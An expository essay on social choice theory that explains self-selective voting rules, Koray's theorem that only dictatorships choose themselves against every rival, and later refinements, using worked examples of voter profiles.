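# Voting rules that choose themselves, and the regress of deciding how to decide

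## The problem of voting on the voting rule

A voting rule is a procedure that takes the preferences of a group's members and returns a decision. There are many such rules, and they often give different results for the same ballots. For example, one candidate may win if the group counts only first choices, and another if it also gives credit for second choices. So a group has to settle on a rule before it votes. If its members disagree about the rule as well, the obvious democratic answer is to vote on that too, but this meta-vote (a vote whose options are voting rules) also needs a rule for counting it.

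Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Calculus of Consent*, ran into this difficulty while trying to build a theory of constitutions from the choices of individuals. They wanted to know when a person would prefer to leave some activity to collective decision rather than to private choice. She cannot answer until she knows how the collective will decide, because she may like control by a small ruling group much less than control by a simple majority or by full consensus. But the constitutional decision that fixes the rule is also collective, and the group could reach it in any of several ways, so she needs to know the rule for that decision too. Whatever rule she assumes, she can still ask how that rule is chosen. Buchanan and Tullock called this a problem of "infinite regression" and avoided it by assuming unanimous consent at the last level. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to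 Choose*, credit them with being the first to raise the issue, and add that they ultimately sidestepped it.

Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into group decisions, later worked out what would happen if a group actually voted on its voting rule. To follow their work, the reader needs a few voting rules and an example to apply them to.

### Several ways to count the same ballots

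Suppose 100 voters must choose one of three options, a, b and c. Forty rank them a > b > c, meaning a first, b second and c third. Another 35 rank them c > b > a, and the remaining 25 rank them b > c > a. A list of every voter's ranking is called a profile. The rules below are standard, and *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) formally defines them all.

Plurality counts only first places. Option a therefore wins with 40, against 35 for c and 25 for b, even though the other 60 voters rank it last.

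Plurality with runoff (here just "runoff") starts the same way. If no option has more than half of the first places, the two leaders go to a second round. Here the leaders are a and c. The 25 voters who like b best prefer c to a, so c wins by 60 to 40.

With three options, the Borda rule gives 2 points for each first place on a ballot, 1 for each second place and 0 for each last place. Option a gets 80 points (40 × 2), option c gets 95 (35 × 2 + 25), and option b gets 125 (40 + 35 + 25 × 2). So b wins, even though it has the fewest first places.

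Antiplurality, which Grossi lists as "veto", gives one point to every option on a ballot except the one ranked last, so the option with the fewest last places wins. Nobody ranks b last, so b wins here as well.

Many people find the Condorcet winner a natural benchmark. This is an option that would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote. In the example it is b, which beats a by 60 to 40 and c by 65 to 35. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner, because majorities can form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Even when there is one, the Borda rule can fail to elect it. Grossi describes a stylized American presidential election in which Gore would beat every rival one-on-one but Borda elects Bush.

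Theorists sort voting rules by the conditions they meet, and three matter throughout this subject. A rule is *anonymous* if it treats all voters alike, so two voters could trade ballots without changing the result. It is *neutral* if it treats all options alike, so if every voter swapped a and b on the ballot, a and b would swap places in the result. It is *unanimous* if it picks an option whenever every voter ranks that option first.

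Leaving ties aside, plurality, runoff and Borda meet all of these conditions. Antiplurality is not quite unanimous, because if all 100 voters ranked a > b > c, neither a nor b would have any last places and the two would tie. A dictatorship, which always returns one fixed voter's favourite, is neutral and unanimous but not anonymous. A requirement that two thirds of the voters approve any change is anonymous but not neutral, since it favours the status quo.

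If two voters disagree about two options, no rule can treat the voters alike, treat the options alike and still pick a single winner. Most of the formal work on rules that choose themselves requires single winners, so it also needs a way to break ties.

### Ranking rules by their results

People have long chosen voting rules to get the outcomes they want. Grossi retells a case from the Roman Senate, in which a consul had died and nobody knew whether he had killed himself or his freedmen had killed him. Some senators wanted to acquit the freedmen, some to banish them and some to execute them. The Senate usually voted in stages, first on guilt and then on the penalty, which would have led to banishment. Pliny, who was in the chair and favoured acquittal, demanded a plurality vote among the three proposals because acquittal had the largest block of supporters.

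The theory generalizes Pliny's case. In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, Koray and Slinko assume that voters judge a rule only by the option it would pick. If F(R) is the option that rule F picks at profile R, a voter prefers F to G exactly when she prefers F(R) to G(R), and she is indifferent between the rules when F(R) and G(R) are the same option. Every profile of voters' rankings of options therefore induces a profile of their rankings of rules.

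Now the 100 voters choose which rule to use from plurality, runoff and Borda. Plurality selects a, runoff selects c and Borda selects b.

| Voters | Ranking of options | Induced ranking of rules |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | a > b > c | plurality > Borda > runoff |
| 35 | c > b > a | runoff > Borda > plurality |
| 25 | b > c > a | Borda > runoff > plurality |

Each rule wins this meta-vote if the group uses it to count the ballots. Under plurality, plurality wins with 40 first places. Under runoff, Borda drops out in the first round and runoff beats plurality by 60 to 40. Under Borda, plurality gets 80 points, runoff 95 and Borda 125.

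Each rule chooses itself because the rules are neutral and each option has exactly one rule on the menu that leads to it. The right-hand column of the table is therefore the middle column with new names: "plurality" for a, "runoff" for c, "Borda" for b. Renaming the options doesn't affect how a neutral rule chooses, so if the rule picks a certain option from the original profile, it must pick that option's replacement from the renamed profile. The replacement is the rule that leads to that option, which is the rule itself. The argument works for any neutral rules and any number of options, provided that rules and options match one to one.

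A rule is *self-selective*, for a given profile of preferences and a given menu of rules, if it picks itself when the group uses it to decide the meta-vote. The economist Semih Koray introduced the idea in 2000 in *Self-selective social choice functions verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorems*. The paper proves that, with three or more options, a neutral and unanimous rule is self-selective at every profile and against every set of rival rules only if it is a dictatorship.

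Koray and Slinko call a rule inconsistent if it fails the test, because it rejects itself by its own standard. That seems a fair criticism, but passing the test counts much less in a rule's favor than failing counts against it. In the example, three rules pass at the same profile but elect three different winners, so the meta-vote doesn't help the group choose between them. Anyone who can decide how to count the meta-vote can decide whether a, b or c wins.

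Published examples show the same pattern. Koray and Slinko give a profile of 19 voters and four options, with a menu of Borda, plurality, runoff and any rule that picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Four voters rank the options a > c > b > d, four rank them b > a > c > d, five c > a > b > d and six d > b > a > c. The Borda winner is a, the Condorcet winner is b (by 10 votes to 9 against both a and c), the runoff winner is c and the plurality winner is d, which 13 of the 19 voters rank last. Each rule picks a different option, so each rule also picks itself. Diss, Louichi and colleagues give a smaller example in *On the stability of a scoring rules set under the IAC hypothesis*, with 11 voters and three options, in which plurality, Borda and antiplurality each pick a different option and each pick themselves.

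The outcome of the meta-vote can depend on how voters break ties when two rules choose the same option. Suppose the 100 voters add antiplurality to their menu. Antiplurality and Borda both choose b, so every voter is indifferent between them. With four rules on the menu, a Borda ballot gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. If every voter ranks Borda just ahead of antiplurality, Borda wins with 225 points. If they all reverse that order, antiplurality gets the 225 points and Borda does not select itself. Borda still passes Koray and Slinko's test, because their definition requires only that *some* way of breaking the ties lets the rule select itself.

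Requiring a rule to choose itself under every way of breaking ties would be useless. When all the rules on a menu lead to the same option, every voter is indifferent between them, and one way of breaking the ties is for everyone to rank the same rival first. Any unanimous rule would then have to choose that rival instead of itself.

Removing a rule from the menu can also change which rule wins. If the choice is only between plurality and Borda, each voter is in effect choosing between a and b, and 60 of the 100 prefer b. Borda therefore wins the meta-vote when it is counted by plurality. Plurality selects itself when all three rules are on the menu, even though the voters' preferences are the same in both cases.

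Borda also sometimes fails to select itself. In another of Koray and Slinko's examples, two of three voters have the ranking a > b > c > d > e and the third has e > b > c > d > a. Option b wins under Borda, with 9 points to 8 for a. If the voters must choose between Borda and the dictatorship of the first voter, which leads to a, two of the three prefer the dictatorship. Borda is equivalent to majority voting when there are only two options, so it selects the dictatorship.

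### What the voters know and what they care about

One of the 40 people who favour a needs to know how the other 99 will vote to tell that plurality will serve her. Koray and Slinko assume that she does know. This is plausible for a committee that faces one decision and has a good idea of where everyone stands, but much less plausible for a constitution that will govern decisions nobody has thought of yet. Requiring a rule to pick itself at every profile partly addresses this worry, because the requirement doesn't depend on which profile turns up. But at each profile, the voters in the model still know exactly what they will get.

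Barbera and Jackson drop that assumption. Each of their voters knows only how likely she is to favour the change in a future proposal, and she prefers the rule that gives her the best chance of being on the winning side. Gafni's *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) uses a more general version, in which voters hold beliefs about all the ways future votes might fall. These voters also rank rules by results, but the results are expected rather than known.

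The other assumption is that voters care only about results. Diss and colleagues call this consequentialism, using the word more narrowly than moral philosophers do, to mean only that voters judge a rule by the option it would select. To illustrate a rule that does not select itself, they mention Spain, where the king inherited a dictatorship after Franco's death but asked for a democratic constitution. The example fits the assumption poorly, because a dictator gets his favourite option in every decision, so one who cared only about the options chosen could never strictly prefer another rule. The king must have valued democracy for its own sake or considered consequences outside the model, such as whether he could have kept power at all. Koray and Slinko grant that voters may have ethical objections to a rule that would benefit them, but doubt that anyone can entirely ignore the immediate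 consequences.

The test of self-selectivity also assumes that everyone votes honestly in the meta-vote, since it applies each rule to the voters' true rankings. In the running example's plurality count, plurality wins with 40 votes, yet the other 60 voters all rank it last. If the 25 whose favourite is Borda had voted for runoff instead, runoff would have won by 60 to 40. Passing the test therefore shows that a rule is consistent with itself, but not that it would still win if its opponents voted strategically.

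### Three questions

It is easy to run together three questions about voting on voting rules.

Koray asks whether a rule picks itself from a menu of rules. The rules on the menu have equal status, none of them is already in use, and the menu can be as long as one likes.

One test of a voting rule is whether a group using it would vote to replace it with a single rival rule. The draft constitution for the European Union, for example, let the European Council move ministers from unanimity to a qualified majority, but only by a unanimous decision of its own. Barbera and Jackson call a rule self-stable if no rival could replace it in such a vote, and Gafni calls much the same property "self-maintaining". Barbera and Jackson stress that this requirement differs from Koray's. The rule in force has a special standing as the status quo, so it only has to avoid defeat, and nobody has to positively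 choose it.

A rule can choose itself from a menu and still lose a majority vote against a single alternative. In one profile of 100 voters, plurality, runoff and Borda each choose themselves from the menu of three. But if the voters already use plurality, a proposal to switch to either Borda or runoff would pass by 60 votes to 40. If they already use runoff, a switch to Borda would pass by 65 to 35. Only Borda would survive a challenge from either of the others. If changing the rule required two thirds of the votes, plurality would stay in force even though 60 of the 100 voters wanted to replace it.

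*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) proves that a neutral rule chooses itself over every single rival at every profile if and only if it meets Koray's full standard of choosing itself from every menu of rules. A neutral rule that falls short of that standard must therefore lose to some single rival at some profile. Hermida-Rivera (2025) observes that most democratic societies either use a different rule to decide whether to replace their voting rule or put it to a vote against just one alternative. He suggests that one reason may be the difficulty of finding acceptable rules that choose themselves.

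*Does the series of choices ever end?* Buchanan and Tullock started from this question, and answering either of the others does not settle it. Testing whether Borda picks itself presupposes that the group counts the meta-vote by Borda, and someone who prefers plurality will want to know why it should. A written constitution usually deals with this by naming a separate rule for amendments, but there could be a further rule for amending that rule, and so on upward. Barbera and Jackson mention this possibility in a footnote and credit it to Randy Calvert. Their own model stops at two levels, which they point out amounts to using the same amendment threshold at every level above.

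In the running example, the 100 voters cannot settle a disagreement about how to count the meta-vote by voting on that too. Counting the meta-vote by plurality leads to plurality and then to a, counting it by runoff leads to runoff and then to c, and counting it by Borda leads to Borda and then to b. The groups of 40, 35 and 25 voters therefore rank the three proposals just as they ranked the options, and each rule again picks itself. The same thing happens at every higher level. The regress does not arise in profiles where every rule on the menu leads to the same option, at least if the voters care only about results, because they then have no reason to disagree about the rule.

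## Why only a dictatorship chooses itself against every rival

In the example of the 100 voters, plurality, runoff and Borda all choose themselves, so the test gives the group no reason to prefer any one of them. But the example covers only one set of preferences and three rules. A harder test would require a rule to choose itself whatever the voters' preferences and whichever rules it competed against. If exactly one reasonable rule passed, the group would have an argument for it that didn't depend on who liked which option. Koray set this harder test in 2000 and showed that no rule most people would call reasonable can pass it.

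### What the theorem says

A rule is *universally self-selective* if it picks itself at every profile, with any number of options, and from every finite menu of neutral rules that includes it. *Self-selective social choice functions verify arrow and gibbard-satterthwaite theorems* proves that, with three or more options, a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial. *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules* (2025) specifies that this holds on the "unrestricted strict preference domain", where voters rank the options without ties and any combination of rankings can occur.

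The set of voters stays fixed, but the number of options can vary. A rule in this theory must be able to choose from two or more options, because a menu may contain two rules or twenty. Koray and Slinko add that a society choosing a voting rule can't know how many options its future votes will offer. A neutral rule's result depends only on how voters rank the options, not on what the options are called, so a group can apply it to a list of voting rules as easily as to a list of candidates.

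The unanimity requirement excludes the anti-dictatorship, a rule that always picks the option one fixed voter ranks last. This rule also passes the test, because no other rule can lead to an outcome that voter likes less. She can therefore always rank the anti-dictatorship last among the rules, and it then chooses itself. Koray and Slinko prove that, with at least three voters and no unanimity requirement, dictatorships and anti-dictatorships are the only neutral rules that pass.

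### How the test treats ties

When several rules on a menu lead to the same option, a rule passes Koray's test if it chooses itself under at least one way of ordering them.

This is a real concession. Şenocak (2009), in *Universally Selection-Closed Families of Social Choice Functions*, a thesis that Koray supervised, adapts an example from Koray with four voters and three options:

| Voter | Ranking of options |
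|---|---|
| 1 | b > a > c |
| 2 | a > c > b |
| 3 | c > b > a |
| 4 | a > b > c |

Plurality and Borda both pick *a*. A third rule, which I'll call "half-support" for want of a standard name, picks every option that at least half of the voters prefer to each alternative.

Here a and b both qualify. When several options qualify, the rule picks voter 1's favourite among them if the ballot has an odd number of options, and voter 2's if it has an even number. This ballot has three options, so the rule picks b.

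The four voters now choose among the three rules. Voters 1 and 3 want half-support, while voters 2 and 4 want plurality or Borda and don't mind which. If everyone ranks Borda just ahead of plurality, Borda gets 6 points, half-support 4 and plurality 2, so Borda chooses itself. Plurality helps Borda only because Borda earns points when voters rank plurality below it. Without plurality, the voters split two against two. Şenocak's version of Borda breaks the tie in favour of voter 3, who prefers half-support, so Borda rejects itself. Half-support also rejects itself, because voter 2 breaks the tie when there are two rules, and she prefers Borda.

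The stricter test requires a rule to choose itself however the voters break ties. Every unanimous rule fails this test, including dictatorship, since the dictator might rank a tied rival first. Koray and Slinko observe that only a constant rule, which returns the same name whatever is on the ballots, could pass, and such a rule isn't neutral. The strict test would therefore reject every rule in the theory without distinguishing between them. The generous test requires only that a rule choose itself under some ordering of the tied rules, so failing it is more informative, because the rule would fail under any ordering.

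### Dropping the losing options

Koray and Slinko later proved the theorem again as a special case of a more general result. Assuming unanimity from the start makes their argument short enough to go through in full.

Suppose a universally self-selective rule F picks option x at some profile. For any subset of the options that contains x, we can build a menu with exactly one rule for each option in the subset, using F for x and some other neutral rule for each of the others. Such rules always exist. For example, if voter 1 ranks y third, "choose whatever voter 1 ranks third" is a neutral rule that picks y.

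No two rules on this menu lead to the same option, so there are no ties to break. The voters' rankings of the rules are their rankings of the remaining options with the names changed. F must pick itself from the menu, and because F is neutral, it must also pick x from the remaining options. Removing losing options therefore never changes F's choice, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

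Plurality's winner can change when a losing option drops out, which is why plurality chooses Borda over itself in the 100-voter example when those are the only two rules available. Plurality picks a from the three options, but if c drops out, the 35 voters who liked c best support b instead, and b wins by 60 to 40. Runoff has the same problem. It picks c, but if a drops out, b beats c by 65 to 35, so runoff also chooses Borda over itself.

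Borda chooses itself at that profile, but *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* gives one where it doesn't. Three voters rank four options x > y > z > w and two rank them y > z > w > x. Plurality picks x and Borda picks y. Three of the five voters prefer plurality, so Borda picks plurality over itself. In the paper's other profile, two voters rank x first, while the remaining three have different favourites and all rank x last. Everyone ranks y first or second. Plurality again picks x and Borda y, but this time three of the five prefer Borda, so plurality picks Borda over itself.

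These menus have only two rules, as did the ballots in three referendums that the same paper mentions. Switzerland adopted proportional representation in 1918 with 66.8% of the vote, New Zealand adopted a mixed-member proportional system in 1993 with 53.6%, and the United Kingdom kept first-past-the-post in 2011 with 67.9%.

Requiring a rule to choose itself against one rival at a time is no weaker than requiring it to do so against several at once, because it also forces independence. Suppose that removing some losing options changed F's choice from x to y. With all the options present, F leads to x, so it must choose itself over a rival that leads to y. By neutrality, it must then pick x when only x and y are available. With the losing options removed, F leads to y, and the same reasoning requires it to pick y when only x and y are available. F can't do both, because everyone's preferences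 between x and y are the same in both cases.

### From pairs to a ranking

Independence makes F's choices between pairs of options transitive. Suppose that at some profile F picks x over y, and y over z. If F picked z from all three, it would still pick z after we dropped x, which contradicts its choice of y over z. If it picked y, it would still pick y after we dropped z, which contradicts its choice of x over y. So F picks x from all three, and dropping y shows that it picks x over z as well. F's choices between pairs therefore rank all the options for the group.

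Majority voting can't guarantee this. Suppose 40 of the 100 voters now rank the options a > b > c, 35 rank them b > c > a, and 25 rank them c > a > b. Then a beats b by 65 to 35, b beats c by 75 to 25, and c beats a by 60 to 40.

Every familiar rule from the previous section reduces to majority voting when there are only two options (ties aside), so each must choose some rival over itself in this example. Plurality picks a. A dictatorship of any one of the 25 voters who like c best would lead to c, and 60 voters prefer c to a, so plurality chooses that dictatorship over itself. Borda picks b, with 110 points to 105 for a and 85 for c, but voters prefer a to b by 65 to 35, so Borda chooses plurality over itself. Resolving cycles more cleverly wouldn't help, because whatever option a rule picks, a majority prefers some other option, and there is always a neutral rule that leads to it.

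### From everyone to one voter

A rule that passes the test must therefore sometimes side with a minority, and the rest of the proof shows how small that minority can be. A group of voters is *decisive* for x over y if F picks x whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Because F is neutral, a group that is decisive for one pair of options is decisive for all pairs. Because F always picks one of the two options, exactly one camp is decisive whenever the voters divide into two camps.

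Split the 100 voters into two halves, then, and one half must be decisive. Split that half again into two groups of 25, G and H, and suppose the voters have these preferences:

| Voters | Ranking of options |
|---|---|
| G (25) | a > b > c |
| H (25) | b > c > a |
| The other 50 | c > a > b |

G and H together are decisive and both prefer b to c, so F picks b over c. If F picks b over a, H is decisive, because only its members prefer b to a. If F picks a over b, then by transitivity it must also pick a over c, which makes G decisive, because only its members prefer a to c. Either way, 25 voters can now overrule the other 75.

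The same argument applies to the 25, and to each smaller group that results. Even if the larger part is always decisive, the group shrinks from 25 to 13, then to 7, 4, 2 and finally 1.

So there is one voter who gets her way when all the others disagree with her. The proof must also show that she still gets her way when some of them agree with her. Take any group that contains her. Suppose she ranks the options a > b > c, the rest of her group ranks them b > a > c, and everyone outside it ranks them b > c > a. She alone prefers a to b, so F picks a over b. Everyone prefers b to c, so by unanimity F picks b over c. By transitivity, F picks a over c, and the voters who prefer a to c are exactly the members of her group. Every group she belongs to is therefore decisive.

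Her preference now settles every choice between two options. By independence, the option F picks from a longer list must also beat each of the others in a two-way choice. That option must therefore be her favourite, so F is her dictatorship.

Both of these profiles need a third option. With only two options and two rules to vote on, majority voting with an odd number of voters would always choose itself, because the voters who preferred the option it picks would also prefer the rule.

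### Why a dictatorship passes

Dictatorships do pass. A dictatorship leads to the dictator's favourite option, so no other rule can lead to anything she likes better. If a rival leads to the same option, she is indifferent between the two rules, and the generous treatment of ties lets her rank her own dictatorship first. Since only her ballot counts, the dictatorship chooses itself.

A dictatorship can also win a vote held under another rule. In the three-voter example from the previous section, two voters have the ranking a > b > c > d > e and one has e > b > c > d > a. Borda elects b, and the dictatorship of voter 1 elects a. When Borda is used to choose between these two rules, it selects the dictatorship.

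The trouble comes from c and d, which all three voters place below b. They widen the gap between b and a on the third voter's ballot, where a comes last. Without them, a gets 4 points, b 3 and e 2, so Borda switches to a. Adding the dictatorship of voter 3, which leads to e, turns this into a meta-vote. From a menu of Borda and the dictatorships of voters 1 and 3, Borda picks the dictatorship of voter 1, which gets 4 points to Borda's 3.

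Voter 2 happens to want the same things as voter 1 this time, and isn't expressing a preference for being ruled by voter 1.

### The link to Arrow and to strategic voting

The title of Koray's paper refers to two older theorems. One, which Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, concerns methods that turn every profile into a full ranking for the group, rather than just a winner. Arrow required that the group rank x above y whenever every voter does, and that its ranking of x and y depend only on how the voters rank those two. With three or more options, only dictatorships meet both requirements.

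Arrow's second requirement is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it differs from the condition above. In Arrow's version, all the options stay on the ballot and voters may change their minds about the ones not being compared, whereas in Koray's setting the losing options leave the ballot. The step from pairs to a ranking connects the two conditions. If one ranks the options by F's choices between pairs, the ranking of x and y can depend only on what voters think of x and y.

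Koray uses this connection in his proof. A universally self-selective rule that is neutral and unanimous produces methods for ranking the options that satisfy both independence and the Pareto property (the group never chooses an option if there is another that every voter prefers). By Arrow's theorem, only dictatorships are then possible. The proof by shrinking groups is less direct, and Koray and Slinko say that they follow the ideas of Arrow's original proof.

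The other theorem concerns *strategy-proof* rules, under which no voter can ever get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that if a strategy-proof rule can elect any of three or more options, it is a dictatorship.

Koray shows that, for neutral and unanimous rules, universal self-selectivity is equivalent to strategy-proofness together with independence, and also to monotonicity together with independence. Monotonicity usually means that a winning option still wins if voters change their rankings without anyone moving another option above it.

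Strategy-proofness is not enough by itself. Suppose a rule picks voter 1's favourite when the number of options is odd and voter 2's favourite when it is even. (Şenocak uses a similar device, a rule that switches between one voter's dictatorship and her anti-dictatorship.) Nobody can gain by lying to this rule, and it is neutral and unanimous. If there are three options, and voter 1 likes a best while voter 2 likes c best, the rule picks a. But when the voters use it to choose between itself and a rival rule that leads to c, there are only two options, so voter 2 decides and picks the rival. Independence prevents this by making the rule behave consistently as the number of options changes.

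The proof depended almost entirely on independence. After establishing it, the proof used only independence, neutrality and unanimity. Any rule with those three properties is therefore a dictatorship, which makes it strategy-proof and monotonic.

### How much a failure counts against a rule

The theorem might look like an argument for dictatorship, or at least a serious embarrassment for every other rule. I think neither follows.

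Each of the 100 voters could be the dictator, and all 100 dictatorships pass. If the voters disagree about the options, the dictatorships give different results and each chooses itself, so the group is no closer to a decision than it was with plurality, runoff and Borda.

The definition requires a rule to choose itself against every rival at every profile, so a single profile where it rejects itself in favor of a single rival is enough for it to fail. The theorem doesn't distinguish between a rule that fails at one profile in a million and one that fails at half of them. How often the familiar rules other than dictatorship fail has to be calculated separately.

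*Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* considers the case where voters' preferences always produce a Condorcet winner, both among the options and among the rules. The rule that picks the Condorcet winner then always chooses itself, because a majority that prefers its option to a rival rule's option also prefers the rule to that rival. It is the only neutral, unanimous and anonymous rule that does, because any other sometimes fails to pick the Condorcet winner and then loses a two-way vote to the Condorcet rule. So a society could have a universally self-selective rule without a dictator if it were sure it would never face a majority cycle, but few societies can be sure of that.

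Asking for less from each rule doesn't help much. Şenocak tests families of rules instead of single rules. A family passes if each member, when used to count the meta-vote, can pick some member of the family, not necessarily itself. Borda and half-support, which each picked the other in the four-voter example, pass as a family on that menu. But if half-support faces the dictatorship of voter 3, which leads to c, the voters split two against two, and voter 2 breaks the tie in favor of the dictatorship. Şenocak proves that, apart from the family of all neutral rules, which passes trivially, the only families that pass everywhere consist entirely of dictatorships and anti-dictatorships. According to Koray and Slinko, letting rules return several winners doesn't produce interesting new examples either, and leads back to the Condorcet rule.

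The weakest point of the test is probably the choice of rivals. For each remaining option, however unpopular, the proof needs a rule that chooses it, whether or not anyone would propose that rule. "Choose whatever voter 1 ranks third" counts as a rival even at a profile where every voter, including voter 1, would prefer something else. Koray and Slinko object that a rule has to select itself even alongside the "most ridiculous rules that no society will ever contemplate using". They also report that Koray's proof depended on inefficient rules of this kind, which a society could reasonably ban before it voted.

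## What changes when some rival rules are excluded

Banning inefficient rules before a society votes on how to vote would leave plurality, Borda and the other ordinary rules with fewer rivals to beat, so one of them might pass the test after all.

Koray and Unel (2003), in *Characterization of self-selective social choice functions on the tops-only domain*, restricted the menu to "tops-only" rules and found that a neutral and unanimous rule of this kind is still self-selective only if it is a dictatorship. Koray and Slinko describe the restriction as requiring every rule to pick an option that at least one voter ranks first. Plurality meets this requirement, but Borda doesn't because it can elect an option that nobody ranks first.

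Koray and Slinko also show that the rivals in this case don't have to be ridiculous, since the dictatorships of the individual voters are enough. Suppose a rule always picks somebody's first choice, and chooses itself from every menu made up of itself and some dictatorships. Then either it is a dictatorship, or it picks whichever of the options ranked first by somebody a particular voter likes least.

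Koray and Unel's result excludes this odd second possibility, probably because a tops-only rule, in the usual sense of the term, uses only each voter's first choice. Its outcome therefore cannot depend on which of the other voters' favourites voter 1 likes least.

### A standard set before the vote

Koray and Slinko's general framework starts from a standard that determines which options are acceptable for each profile. Every rule on the menu must always pick an acceptable option. Their main example is efficiency, where an option is acceptable unless there is another that every voter prefers.

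Koray and Slinko place three conditions on the standard. It must be neutral, like the rules themselves. It must be *hereditary*, meaning that acceptable options stay acceptable when other options leave the ballot. And it must be *tops-inclusive*, which mainly means that it never excludes an option that somebody ranks first. Tops-inclusiveness also requires any standard that sometimes accepts an inefficient option to always accept every voter's second choice. They defend this requirement on grounds of fairness. If one voter's second or third choice is accepted although everyone prefers something else, the other voters can fairly ask for the same treatment.

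They prove that, with at least three voters, only two kinds of rule can choose themselves over all the rivals such a standard allows. One is a dictatorship, and the other always picks the same voter's worst acceptable option.

Since the standard can't exclude anyone's first choice, it can't exclude dictatorships. Banning dictatorships by name wouldn't avoid the theorem, which only requires enough rivals that, at every profile, some rule leads to each acceptable option. Suppose several rules each follow voter 1 except at a few profiles, which differ from rule to rule. None of them is a dictatorship, but at every profile at least one of them picks voter 1's first choice, as a dictatorship would.

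Much of the proof in the previous section still works when inefficient rules are excluded. The steps that shrank the decisive group used a profile in which each of the three options was somebody's first choice, so all three were efficient. Some voter therefore still gets her way when all the others disagree with her. But the step that extended her power to every other case used a profile in which everyone preferred b to c. Option c is inefficient there, so no permitted rule leads to it and the step fails. As a result, the proof no longer rules out the rule that picks one voter's worst efficient option.

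### One voter's worst efficient option

Here is a small case with three voters and four options:

| Voter | Ranking of options |
|---|---|
| 1 | a > b > c > d |
| 2 | b > a > d > c |
| 3 | c > a > b > d |

Everyone prefers a to d, so d is inefficient. The other three options are efficient because each is somebody's first choice. Voter 1 likes c least among them, so the worst-efficient-option rule for voter 1 picks c.

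The worst-efficient-option rule chooses itself when the other rules on the menu are Borda, which leads to a, and the dictatorship of voter 2, which leads to b. Voter 3 ranks the worst-efficient-option rule first, so it is efficient among the three rules, and voter 1 ranks it last.

The worst-efficient-option rule would not choose itself if the society allowed inefficient rivals. The ordinary anti-dictatorship of voter 1 leads to d. In a choice between the two rules, voters 1 and 3 prefer c to d, and voter 2 prefers d to c. Both rules are now efficient, because the rules leading to a and b, which made d inefficient, are no longer available. Voter 1 likes the anti-dictatorship less, so the worst-efficient-option rule picks the anti-dictatorship over itself.

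Koray and Slinko present this rule as a real alternative to dictatorship. They point out that its choice is always efficient and depends on everybody's opinion, and they write that it "does not give anybody an unfair advantage". That last claim has some merit, since the rule treats voters 2 and 3 alike. They could trade ballots without changing the result.

The rule is unfair to voter 1, though, and it can give great power to whoever disagrees with her. Suppose that 100 voters face two options, that voter 1 and 98 others prefer x, and that one person prefers y. Both options are efficient, so the rule picks y. With more options, if someone's ranking is exactly the reverse of voter 1's, every option is efficient and that person gets his favourite, whatever the other 98 want.

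The claim looks even weaker if voter 1 can lie, because understanding the rule then gives her nearly the power of a dictator. In the three-voter case, she wants a but can report b > c > d > a. No option beats a on all three ballots, so a is still efficient, and the rule picks it because it is now last on her ballot. In general, she can get any option chosen by ranking it last, unless the other voters all prefer the same alternative to it.

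### Copies on the menu

Several rules may lead to the same option. Voters then rank those rules next to each other, in an order that may vary from voter to voter, much as they rank near-identical candidates, which theorists call clones. Koray and Slinko give the familiar example of a clone who splits a leading candidate's vote and lets the runner-up win.

Whether the worst-acceptable-option rule passes depends on how the standard treats clones. Suppose the three voters above add the dictatorship of voter 3 to their menu. Like the worst-efficient-option rule, it leads to c. If everyone ranks the worst-efficient-option rule just ahead of the dictatorship, the dictatorship becomes inefficient and drops out. The worst-efficient-option rule remains and still chooses itself.

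Koray and Slinko call a standard *resistant to cloning* if, whenever some acceptable options acquire clones and others perhaps withdraw, the clones can be ranked so that the remaining original options, and nothing else, are acceptable. Efficiency has this property. So does the standard that accepts only first choices, because a voter who likes an option best can rank the original ahead of its clones.

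A slightly looser standard, which accepts any option that somebody ranks first or second, is not resistant. In Koray and Slinko's example, voter 1 ranks the options a > c > d > b, while voters 2 and 3 rank them b > a > d > c. Options a, b and c are acceptable, and the rule that picks voter 2's worst acceptable option chooses c. The menu of rules contains this rule, Borda, the dictatorship of voter 1, and plurality. Borda and the dictatorship both choose a, and plurality chooses b. Voter 1 therefore ranks Borda and the dictatorship in her top two places and the worst-acceptable-option rule third, while the other voters rank it last. However the voters break their ties, nobody ranks this rule first or second, so it is no longer acceptable and can't choose itself.

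The same problem arises if the standard also accepts third choices, or if it relaxes efficiency by tolerating an option when everyone prefers just one other option to it. Only the dictatorships survive under these looser standards. Allowing more rivals leaves fewer surviving rules, as expected, but the rule eliminated here fails because its rivals duplicate one another.

Adding clones can also make a rule choose itself. In the earlier example with three voters and five options, Borda rejected itself because two of the three voters preferred the dictatorship of voter 1. Two variants of Borda that differ from it only in how they break ties would lead to the same option. If these variants are added and every voter ranks the original just ahead of them, the original gets 7 points and the dictatorship gets 6, so Borda chooses itself.

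Şenocak studies a weaker test that allows related rules to be added to the menu. A family of rules passes if, for each member and any set of rules from outside the family, other members can be added so that the original member and all those added choose themselves. Within a certain class of scoring rules (rules that give points for places on a ballot), the families that pass are the "strict" ones, where each place is worth more than the one below. Plurality is not strict because every place below first is worth zero points.

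This makes it hard to count Borda's success at the weaker test in its favour. The two extra rules differ from Borda only in the rare case of a tie, yet adding them changes the result while the voters and options stay the same, so anyone who can add rules to the list can change the result.

### Condorcet rules as the only rivals

*Measuring Self-Selectivity via Generalized Condorcet Rules* (Altuntaş, 2011) restricts which rules count as rivals rather than which options the rivals may pick. It uses a family of rules with a threshold q. An option qualifies if, in a comparison with each other option, at least a share q of the voters prefer it. With an odd number of voters, a threshold of one half gives the usual Condorcet winner. If several options qualify, the rule picks whichever comes first on a fixed list, and if none does, it picks the option at the top of the list.

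Each rule in the family chooses itself over the stricter ones, but not over the more lenient ones if the difference in thresholds is large enough to change the number of voters an option needs.

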